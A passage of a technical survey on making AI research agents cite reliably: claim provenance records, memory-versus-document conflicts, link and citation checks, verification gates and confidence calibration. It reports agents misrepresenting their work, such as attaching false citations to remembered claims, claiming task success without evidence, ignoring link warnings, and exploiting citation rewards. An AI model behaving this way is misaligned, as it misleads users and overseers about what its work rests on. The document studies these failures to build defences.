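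### A record for each claim

Whichever design a builder chooses, the agent needs somewhere to store what it knows about each claim. A workable record has five fields, which are the claim's text, a provenance label, the source, the supporting passage and a date. The label marks the claim as retrieved, remembered, inferred or computed. Here are three records from an agent writing about the Command R+ experiment, whose questions came from a dataset called Natural Questions:

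| Field | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Command R+ cited the planted document in 12% of cases when that document was random. | Google released the Natural Questions dataset in 2019. | Command R+ chooses some citations by matching words. |
| Label | Retrieved | Remembered | Inferred |
| Source | Wallat and colleagues, section 5 | None | Claim 1 |
| Passage | "the model cited these documents in 12% (116/936) cases" | None | None (claim 1 has its own) |
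| Date | Fetched 7 October 2026 | Written 7 October 2026, not looked up | Written 7 October 2026 |

Claim 2 is true, but readers of the record should not treat it as checked. Claim 3 is one of several possible explanations of claim 1. A computed claim would list its inputs in the source field and the calculation in the passage field.

Ordinary code should decide whether a claim is labeled "retrieved" or "remembered", since the model's account of its own sources is uncertain. The code can accept "retrieved" only if the passage exactly matches text in a document fetched during the run. Otherwise it removes the source and relabels the claim as remembered. "Retrieved" then means only that a fetched document contains the passage, since code can't see what happened inside the model.

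If the code logs the time of each claim as well as each fetch, the times can help an auditor catch citations that the agent attached afterwards. A claim made before its source was fetched isn't necessarily wrong, but its citation is a good one to check first. Any note that one agent passes to another should include the record.

hexisteme (2026), in *How to make an AI research agent label facts vs inferences*, a pseudonymous developer's note, describes a similar scheme. The model only extracts and summarizes, and code assigns every label. The program raises an error if anything creates a "fact" without evidence attached, marks old data as stale, and prints a list of what the agent looked for and didn't find. All of this is worth copying, although the note reports no tests.

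Its labels are less useful. A claim counts as a fact if two independent sources or one official data service support it, and everything else is an inference. A figure that the agent read in a single good paper gets the same label as a guess. A record should have separate fields for where a claim came from and how many sources agree on it.

### Training a model to cite its own memory

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests the second design with a task in which a model answers a question from five documents and may cite either a document or its own memory. The model must quote a document word for word to cite it, and cites its memory by writing out a statement with a confidence score. It should refuse to answer only if neither source contains the answer.

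In the RAEL answer format, the model first reviews the documents, then considers what it already knows, then lists its references from both sources, and finally writes the answer with citation marks. The INTRALIGN training method teaches a model to do this well.

The training set has about 1,000 questions from three existing collections. For each question, the target model writes several short documents and several direct answers from memory. A separate model checks what share of the documents contain the correct answer, and that share becomes the confidence score, so four out of five gives 0.8. GPT-4o then writes a full response in the RAEL format, using both the retrieved documents and those the target model wrote from memory. Responses with wrong answers or unsupported citations go back for another attempt. The training also gives extra weight to citation marks and confidence scores, which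 are so short that they might otherwise have little effect on training.

GPT-4o is given the correct answer when it writes these examples, and its prompt instructs it to write as if it were not. The passages where it appears to examine its own knowledge are therefore staged. A model trained on them learns to imitate such an examination but may not learn to perform one.

Shen and colleagues tested each question with and without a document that contained the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions the model could answer from memory. FRONT extracts quotations before it writes and can cite only documents. POSTCITE writes first and then cites the most similar document, or a remembered statement if no document is similar enough.

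| Method | Llama 8B, answer in documents | Llama 8B, answer missing | Llama 70B, answer in documents | Llama 70B, answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRALIGN | 75.9 | 62.2 | 85.7 | 75.6 |
| RAEL prompt, no training | 62.9 | 49.3 | 73.1 | 57.3 |
| FRONT | 72.1 | 48.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| POSTCITE | 71.6 | 48.6 | 64.8 | 53.9 |

When retrieval was poor, INTRALIGN, which lets a model use what it knows, beat FRONT by 14 points on the small model and almost 20 on the large one. However, the 8B model lost about 14 points when retrieval was poor, with or without INTRALIGN training, so the training seems to have raised its accuracy generally rather than protected it against bad retrieval.

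When the documents didn't contain the answer, the cited memory supported the sentence 73% of the time for the small model and 90% for the large one, compared with 59% and 62% for cited documents. But the model writes both the remembered reference and the sentence that cites it, so the two can easily agree even when both are false. The confidence score is better evidence of truth. It differed from the actual rate of correct references by about 10 points on average.

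Two results give reason to doubt the labels. When neither the documents nor the model's memory contained the answer, the trained models refused only about 28% of the time. This was more often than any alternative in the comparison, but they still usually answered without any basis. The models also presented retrieved text as memory. On questions where only the documents contained the answer, 14% of the small model's references to memory included it with prompting alone. Training reduced this to 5% for the small model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the 70B model.

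### When memory and document disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between a document and the model's memory, among documents, and within the memory itself. An agent encounters the first kind whenever a page is wrong or the model's training is out of date.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether models answer from supplied text or from remembered knowledge when the two conflict. The study showed five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked about the same fact. With no other instruction, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time.

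The models had initially answered only some of the questions correctly (62% for GPT-5.5 and 52% for Claude), so many of these cases involved no real conflict. But even in a version where the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the false one for 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right.

The models showed some resistance to the false sentence when they had already given their own answer in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 then followed it 84.0% of the time and Claude 85.1%, and both rates were close to 71% for the best-known facts. An agent that drafts from memory has likewise given its own answer before it opens any page. This helps if the page is wrong, but does harm if the page corrects something the model learned years ago.

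The instruction had the largest effect on whether models followed the document. All five followed it every time when told to use only the document, on a smaller set of 100 questions. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. A designer can therefore largely decide whether a model relies on the document or on its own knowledge, at least with the commercial models. The experiments used single false sentences and mostly questions about films and books, so the rates for long web pages may differ a good deal.

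According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), documents have the least effect on models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. These are the facts an agent most needs to look up. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as who directed a film.

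When the model's memory conflicts with a retrieved document, either can be wrong, so the agent should record both claims separately and search again. If a second independent document supports the retrieved claim, the report should use that claim. If the conflict remains and matters to the user, the report should give the retrieved claim with its citation and mention that it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

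### Planting an altered fact

A designer can use a conflict between a document and what the model remembers to test whether the agent keeps the two apart. If the agent relies on the document, changing the relevant fact in it should change the agent's answer or lead it to cite something else. This reasoning comes from Wallat and colleagues, although they didn't run this version of the test.

The tester first finds questions that the model answers correctly several times in a row without any documents. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that without such a check, nobody knows whether the model could have answered from memory. The tester then copies a real page and changes the fact to a plausible value of the same kind. For *The Dark Knight*, this could mean changing the release year from 2008 to 2006, along with the premiere and every other date that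 depends on it. Careless edits spoil the test. Jeripity Venkata's automatically chosen false answers included an Assyrian king as the father of Rand Paul, which a model may reject simply because it is absurd.

Next, serve the altered page through the agent's own fetching tool, in a closed environment where no other page gives the true date. The outcome depends on both the answer and its label:

| Answer | Label or citation | What it indicates |
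|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Cites the altered page | The agent followed the document |
| 2008 | Cites the altered page | A remembered claim with a false citation |
| 2008 | Marked as remembered, or reported as a conflict | The separation worked |
| 2006 | Marked as remembered | The agent passed the document off as memory |

The second row is the failure that should be counted. Each question also needs a run with the unaltered page, because an agent that gets the date wrong there has a different problem. Code should score the answers by matching the dates, since a judge model has also learned when the film came out. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) warns that judges have to reconcile their own beliefs with the reference answer they are given.

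A good score shows only that the page can override the agent's memory, as it does when the agent writes 2006. When page and memory agree, the agent may still be writing from memory, and this test can't detect that. The test's instructions should match the ones the agent will work under, given how much a single line in the prompt changed the results above.

### Whether to allow labelled memory

Agents should arguably be allowed to use remembered knowledge because retrieval can fail. Searches miss things, paywalls block papers, and some pages are wrong. INTRALIGN's models answered many questions that a system limited to documents got wrong, and an agent that can consult its memory might notice when a page is implausible. Openly allowing memory also lets the model report what it remembers as memory, so it has less reason to attach a citation to make the claim look retrieved.

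One argument for banning remembered claims is that a reader can't check them without redoing the research. Labels that separate remembered claims from retrieved ones are unreliable when the model sets them, and confidence scores are right only on average. The model's memory is also weakest on recent and obscure topics, which people tend to use research agents for. A ban is easier to audit, because any claim without a supporting passage breaks the rule.

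The argument for banning remembered knowledge is stronger for the published report than for the work that leads up to it. An agent can use what it remembers to choose search terms and flag suspicious pages without stating any of it as fact. The report should include a remembered claim only when the user asked for that fact and the search failed, and the same sentence should label the claim as remembered. Even that exception is probably too generous for medical doses, legal citations and similar matters.

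## Checking each citation before the report is released

A record of each claim's source can be wrong. The agent may enter an address that doesn't exist, a page it never opened, or a passage that doesn't fully support the claim. Four checks before release can catch these errors, and two of them need no language model.

### One claim through four checks

Suppose an agent writes, "Half of the links in American court opinions no longer work," and cites a 2014 article by Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues. That article found that 50% of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the content originally cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

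A program first requests each citation's URL, and the citation passes if the server returns a page. If a reference has no link, the program looks up its DOI or title in a scholarly index such as CrossRef.

The citation also passes the next check, in which the program looks for its address in the log of pages the agent fetched during the run. The program should follow redirects and strip tracking codes first, or it will reject pages that the agent read under a slightly different address. It should also confirm that the log holds the article's text and not a login screen.

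Deciding whether the page is on the claim's subject takes some judgment, but a small language model can usually do it. An article about dead links in legal writing clearly qualifies.

The support check needs a judging model. Here the claim fails on two counts. The figure covers the Supreme Court, not American courts in general, and a link that no longer leads to the cited content may still open a page. The agent has to narrow the claim and run the check again. (The second slip is easy to make. The main text of Rao and colleagues' paper says that over 70% of links in the *Harvard Law Review* "no longer resolve", while its appendix says that they no longer lead to the original content.)

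| Check | What runs it | If the citation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address or reference exist? | Code | Remove the citation and treat the claim as unsourced |
| Did the agent fetch it in this run? | Code | Fetch it now and continue |
| Is it on the claim's subject? | A small judging model | Search for another source |
| Does its text support the claim? | A judging model, once code has found the copied passage in the text | Narrow the claim, find another source or delete the claim |

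An agent with a complete fetch log hardly needs the existence check, because it can't have fetched a page that doesn't exist. The check matters more to an auditor who has only the finished report.

Requiring an agent to open every page it cites can make it open many more pages. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. It may have seen extracts from the other 81% in its search results, but a strict rule would still require it to open them.

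None of the four checks tests whether the source is right. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

### Links that never existed

Rao and colleagues tested the links in reports that ten commercial systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. They counted a link as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned an error other than code 403, which many publishers' sites use to block automated requests. They then looked for each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and hallucinated if it had none.

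The share of links that were hallucinated ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links did not resolve. These are older systems, and current ones may do better or worse.

Designers should treat stale and hallucinated links differently. A stale link suggests the search index is out of date, while a hallucinated one suggests the model made up the address. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, so they apparently invented every link that failed. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links failed, but about two-thirds of those were stale.

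Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the pooled links from two research agents were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for eight models that search and answer in one step. The gap mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the agents' 15,430 links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler models, so the gap is weak evidence that longer research produces more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this from outside.

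The hallucinated rate also depends on how complete the archive is. If a real page disappears before the Wayback Machine copies it, the method counts its address as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues admit this in a footnote, but there they also call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out blocked pages, some of which may be dead. However, when they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so leaving them out can hide very few invented links.

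To estimate roughly how much missing copies could matter, suppose the archive holds 80% of the real pages that agents cite. The 6.6% of links from OpenAI's agent that count as stale would then imply that 8.25% were once real (6.6 ÷ 0.8). Subtracting this from the 10.1% that failed leaves about 1.9% hallucinated instead of 3.5%. For Gemini's agent, the same correction lowers the rate only from 13.3% to 12.0%.

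The 80% is an assumption, but an auditor can estimate the true figure by checking how many of the working links have archived copies. Until someone does, the 3–13% range is better read as an estimate than as a lower bound.

### Letting a model correct its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool that sorts links into four groups. A link is live if the server returns the page. If the server returns a "not found" error, the link is dead when the archive has a copy and likely hallucinated when it doesn't. Any other response makes the link unknown.

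With the tool, three models could check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions written by experts. The first two columns of percentages below come from the paper's text, and the other three come from its table of link health.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Dead | Likely hallucinated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 19.7 |
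| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20.2 |

Hallucinated links should be a subset of non-resolving ones, but for GPT-5.1 and Gemini the reported share of hallucinated links is higher than the share of non-resolving links. The most likely reason is that the figures are based on different sets of links. The paper says the non-resolving rates are for the final responses, while the table gives shares of all the links each model proposed, which probably include links it later dropped. The paper doesn't confirm this, and its text also presents the 1.8% and 0.5% as final results.

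Under the less favorable reading, the dead and likely hallucinated links add up to 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 0.7% for Gemini. Claude's sum is 0.5%, so its less favorable figure is the 0.8% in the text. By these figures, each model still cut its broken links at least sixfold, although GPT-5.1's rate no longer falls below 1%. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is also puzzling because it is about twice the 8.5% on the full set of questions, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as failures.

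The unknown links are a bigger problem than the confirmed failures that remain. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the uncorrected answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share also holds after correction, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links are dead links that the tool misses. A program should therefore keep "could not check" as a separate result and send those links to a real browser or a person. Deleting them all would mostly remove real papers that publishers block the tool from reaching.

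A model that has the tool may also fail to use it well. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano called urlhealth, received the warnings and then proposed the same bad links again, for up to 14 rounds. Of the links in its final answers, 7.5% were not live.

The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that has to replace a dead link can pass urlhealth with any working page, so each replacement also has to go through the later checks.

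### Scholarly references

For a paper, the program has to check the title, authors, venue and year as well as the link. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts these details from a PDF and looks for the reference among those it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web and then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A model compares the details with what the search found. The system labels a reference fake if no such work exists, or if the work is real but a detail such as the author list is wrong. It allows some differences in name format and between a preprint and its later journal version.

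The test on references from real manuscripts had 467 fakes and 2,889 correct references:

| Checker | Fakes caught | Correct references flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 444 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 338 | 1,358 |

GPT-5.2 rejected nearly half of the correct references here. On a second test set, which mixed clean references with fakes made by altering real entries, it rejected none of the 3,586 clean references. Testing on the second set alone would have made it seem safe to let GPT-5.2 delete references. Shi and colleagues found that commercial models did not reliably search even when told to, which is a good reason to have code run the lookup and give the model the results.

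CiteAudit's own system does far better, but it wrongly flags 5.2% of correct references, and about one in four of its flags in this test was wrong. The test set had an unusually high share of fakes, at 14%. If 1% of references were fake, the same error rates would produce about 95 correct flags and 511 false ones per 10,000 references. A flag should therefore trigger another lookup before anything is deleted.

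The system's memory of verified references may be a weak point. The system accepts a new reference without an outside search if its similarity score with a stored one exceeds 0.92. A reference with the wrong year or one altered word in the title might well score that high. It would be safer to skip the search only when every field matches.

### Whether the text supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often cited pages support the sentences that cite them. They had 14 models with a search tool write cited reports on 130 research queries. Ordinary code paired each sentence with its citations, and a program fetched the cited pages. A judging model then assessed whether each page was relevant to the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The paper calls the last measure "Fact Check", although it doesn't test whether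 those facts are true.

| Model | Working links | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

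More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. Among the frontier models, the share of citations that passed the support check ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of working links of any frontier model, yet more than half of its citations failed the support check. A system that checked only links would have ranked it above Claude Opus 4.5.

The number of queries behind each row is uncertain. The paper's figures for the share of queries that produced a cited report include 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%. None of these is possible with 130 queries, but they match 25, 29 and 5 out of 30. Every model's success rate fits 30 queries, so each model may have been tested on only 30, or some multiple of 30.

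The support scores are probably too low as well, for several reasons. One may be that the judge didn't receive the whole page. Onweller and colleagues report cutting each source to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance check. They give no length for the support check, but their published algorithm passes the same stored page content to both. If the cut applied to both, any claim that relied on text further down the page would have failed. The opening of a page is usually enough to show its subject, so the cut would produce high relevance and low support, which is the pattern in the table.

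The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that may be the model's own commentary. It scores each sentence against one source at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two papers and cites both can fail twice. It counts uncertain verdicts as failures.

Some claims probably fail the check because their citations are in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) broke chatbot answers into single claims and found that a substantial share were supported by another link in the same answer instead of the one attached. Before deleting a failed claim, a program can often repair the citation by testing the claim against the other pages the agent fetched.

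These objections apply to all 14 models, so they explain the low scores better than they explain the differences between models. Even if the true rates are 10 or 15 points higher, a reader could not rely on most of these models' citations without opening the cited sources.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, for two models. The share of citations with support fell as the limit rose:

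| Tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, mostly in two steps, between 2 and 10 tool calls and between 100 and 150. From 10 to 100 calls, it fell from 46% to 37%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 74% to 59%. The tables don't list the number of citations in each row. The starting points may rest on very few, since a run with two tool calls can't yield many sources and 78.6% is consistent with 11 out of 14.

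Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model mixes up sources more often when it has more of them to combine. That is plausible, but the scoring method could also produce some of the decline. An agent that searches longer may write longer passages with one citation at the end, combine more sources in a sentence, or read longer documents, which lose more text if the program truncates them. Rechecking the same reports one claim at a time against full pages would show how much of the decline remains.

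Until then, designers shouldn't assume that a larger search budget makes citations more reliable. The support check should run on the final text, no matter how many pages the agent has read.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Singha Roy and colleagues tested several models newer than those in Onweller and colleagues' table, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They measured a different fault, though, so their results can't show whether citation support has improved.

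A report commits a fault called smoothing when it draws a conclusion that some sources partly support but that is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. One report concluded that a method of generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than designs built on Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited did find that its token-based model beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings, but the paper's results table also showed the token-based model losing on an automatic benchmark. A support check that looked only for supporting text could pass the claim.

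For each conclusion, Singha Roy and colleagues use one model to search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another to search them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. Further steps group the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion for smoothing from 1 (none) to 5, where 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than its evidence.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, range over four datasets |
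|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These figures cover only the main conclusions of each report, which are harder to support than single facts. A score of 5, which includes outright fabrication, was rare for every system. The most common problem was a missing qualification, and rewording the sentence fixes that without another search.

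The study is also relevant to the overload explanation. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system the correlation between documents cited and smoothing was close to zero (0.03). Comparing products can therefore make citing more documents look harmful when the products differ in other ways. The near-zero correlation doesn't contradict the tool-call experiment, which varied each model's search limit and measured support for individual sentences.

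Searching for contrary evidence is worth adding to the support check, at least for a report's main conclusions. It requires extra model calls for every cited document, so doing it for every date and figure is probably excessive.

### How often judging models are wrong

All of these support figures come from judging models, which make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 76% of 50 sentences, a sample so small that the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to adjust their judge, but don't report how often it was wrong.

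Rao and colleagues' review of earlier work gives accuracy figures for other judges. SemanticCite sorted citations into four levels of support with 84% accuracy. On a set of miscitations confirmed by experts, another system was almost perfectly accurate when it could open the cited paper and 66–80% accurate when the paper was behind a paywall. Without the text, a judge has to rely on an abstract, other papers' descriptions or its memory.

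If a claim is true and the judge learned it in training, the judge may accept a source that never mentions it. A judge from the same family as the writing model is also likely to have learned the same false claims, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. Requiring the judge to quote its support exactly, as Hirsch and colleagues did, makes it harder for the judge to rely on memory. Using a different company's model probably helps too, but it won't remove errors that both models learned from the same web pages.

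A designer can test a judge with little effort before relying on it. The test uses about 100 claims that people have confirmed against their sources, plus a copy of each with one detail altered, such as a changed number or a dropped condition. The judge should accept the originals and reject the copies. The designer should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately, because the two errors harm the finished report in different ways and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which is more common.

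The test should also include true claims, each paired with a relevant page that doesn't state it, because a judge that accepts these pairs is relying on its memory rather than the page.

### Gates the model cannot skip

GPT-5 nano was able to ignore urlhealth's warnings because nothing enforced them. With an external gate, ordinary code outside the model runs the check and excludes failed claims from the report, whatever the model writes.

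Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested this idea on an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. The agent claimed that tasks were complete, and the evidence was files and measurements in MLflow, a program that logs experiments. Before a task runs, an approval gate checks that the agent has specified what evidence will prove success, with no placeholders. After the run, a verification gate checks MLflow to see whether the run finished and the required files exist, and it also checks any measurements the task specifies.

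Chen ran eight tasks through three systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight claims of success lacked evidence in the system that only prompted the model to criticize its own work. Chen reports two false claims out of eight (25%) in the system with only the verification gate and none in the one with both gates.

By Chen's definition of a false claim, the system with one gate let through none, just like the system with two. Chen counts a task as a false claim if the system marks it as verified although its evidence is missing. In both of the cases behind the 25%, Chen describes the verification gate detecting that evidence was missing and blocking the claim. The approval gate did save work, because it caught two badly specified tasks before they ran, but it also blocked a third task that the single-gate system had completed with evidence.

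The 100% for the prompt-only system also needs a caveat, because logging evidence was optional there and some of its claims may have described work that it did but never logged. Chen's tables are inconsistent about whether the single-gate system verified five tasks or six. Each system ran only once, which Chen argues is enough because MLflow always returns the same result for the same run. The check is repeatable, but the model may do something different each time.

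For a research agent, the approval gate would reject a claim record whose source or passage field is empty or holds a placeholder. The release gate would run the four checks on the final text. Code can guarantee that every published citation points to a fetched page and includes a passage from it, but a model judges whether the passage supports the claim, so that check is only as reliable as the model.

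Any gate also needs a limit on retries. Otherwise a model that can't find support may keep rewording the claim until the judge accepts it. The code could, for instance, treat a claim as unsourced after two failed attempts. Chen's system allows at most two retries at each stage.

### Rewarding references that exist

A developer can train a model to write fewer bad references instead of blocking them afterwards. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student's course report, Goyal tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions without a search tool.

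A program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and the model received a reward based on the results:

R = (valid references − 2 × invalid references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references scored −1. After training on about 750 questions, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 test questions with four answers each. Further training raised the share slightly. Goyal ran the training with one random seed and picked the best version using the same 40 questions, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is.

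The reward has a flaw that the report doesn't mention. Goyal set a penalty of −1 for answers without references to keep the model from avoiding citations. But if a share *h* of the references is invalid, the first part of the formula equals 1 − 3*h*, which falls below −1 once *h* exceeds two-thirds. A model with 76.7% invalid references would therefore score higher by citing nothing. The model never learned to stop citing, perhaps because it seldom tried an answer without references, but it might have learned to in a longer or differently tuned run.

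The trained model also learned habits that raised its score without helping the reader. On a niche question, it cited famous papers on other subjects, since the reward checked only that a reference existed. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Leaving out a made-up DOI is an improvement, but it also removes the detail that is easiest for a reader to check.

On 47 test references, the program had a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of about 7.7%. Goyal doesn't say which outcome counts as positive, but the program accepted 35 references, and the rates fit best if it accepted all 34 real references and one of 13 fakes. If so, some invented references could earn a reward, although Goyal describes the program as impossible to fool.

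A stricter reward for a research agent could count only references it fetched during the run, which code can check exactly. Also requiring each reference to support the claim it is cited for would discourage citing famous but irrelevant papers, but a model would have to judge that support. Training would then also reward any wording that leads the judging model to accept an unsupported claim.

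## Estimating how uncertain the agent is

An agent with an abstention threshold needs a number to compare with it, ideally the probability that its answer is correct. Designers can't read that probability directly from a model, so they use substitutes, such as the model's stated confidence or how often it repeats the same answer, which can mislead in different ways.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it answers. This adds a few words of output and works with any model. The scale can also be verbal: *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points.

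Agents' stated confidence is usually too high. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models as web agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. When the agents stated 90–94% confidence, even the better one was right only 53% of the time. The prompt may have contributed by telling the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one.

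When the agent is asked for its confidence also matters. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, asked small search agents for a confidence score after each search and again after the answer. The score given after the last search was closer to the agents' real accuracy than the one given after the answer. The later score mostly followed the earlier one, so asking twice in one conversation doesn't give two independent estimates. Changing the model's internal state at the earlier score shifted the later score up to five times as much as changing it at the answer did.

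### Ranking answers and getting the probabilities right

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right, so 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

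Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The BrowseComp agents' stated confidence ranked their answers well by how likely they were to be correct, but it was badly calibrated, so a user could not read it as a probability. Below 70% stated confidence the agents were almost never right, and above 95% their accuracy was more than double their overall average.

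The opposite also happens. One method tested in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) had a calibration error of only 0.013 on trivia questions but an AUROC of 0.495. A model that is right half the time can get a similar result by stating 50% confidence for every answer, which matches its average accuracy but doesn't help decide which questions to answer.

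### Recalibrating on labelled answers

If a signal ranks well, labelled answers can repair its probabilities. Suppose an agent answers 200 test questions and people mark the answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 85% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| 70% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The AUROC is 0.73, but the calibration error is 48 percentage points. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were correct. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.73. With a threshold of 50%, the original agent answers all 200 questions and gets 37% right, while the recalibrated agent answers only the 80 with the highest confidence and gets 60% right. The calibration error on these 200 answers is now zero because the new confidences were calculated from them, so the designer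 needs new questions to test the recalibration.

For signals that vary continuously, a fitted curve replaces the table. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses a logistic curve:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

Here *z* is the raw signal, and the labelled answers determine *a* and *b*. If *a* is positive, the ranking can't change. Temperature scaling, another common method, divides the model's raw scores for the possible next words by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues chose the constant using 1,000 separate questions.

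Recalibration can't add information to a confidence signal that ranks answers poorly. When Xu, Liang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a search agent's stated confidence, the average calibration error fell from 0.518 to 0.151, but the AUROC was still only 0.538. On all eight datasets, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) was close to 0.25, the score an agent gets by always stating 50%. On seven of the eight, the calibration error also nearly equals the gap between 50% and the agent's accuracy. Scaling seems to have moved the agent's confidence in nearly every answer to about 50%.

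Their own method trains the agent to bet on its answers, with a reward of (2*q* − 1) × *c*, where *q* is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1 and *c* is the stated confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. This raised the AUROC to 0.712 without reducing accuracy. But because the reward is linear in *c*, an agent that expects a quality above one half maximizes its reward by stating at least 0.9, and otherwise by stating 0.1 or less. In theory, the agent learns to separate likely from unlikely answers but has no reason to distinguish 60% from 85%. A reward based on the Brier score gives it a reason to do so, and reached an AUROC of 0.682 in the same comparison.

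### Token probabilities and P(True)

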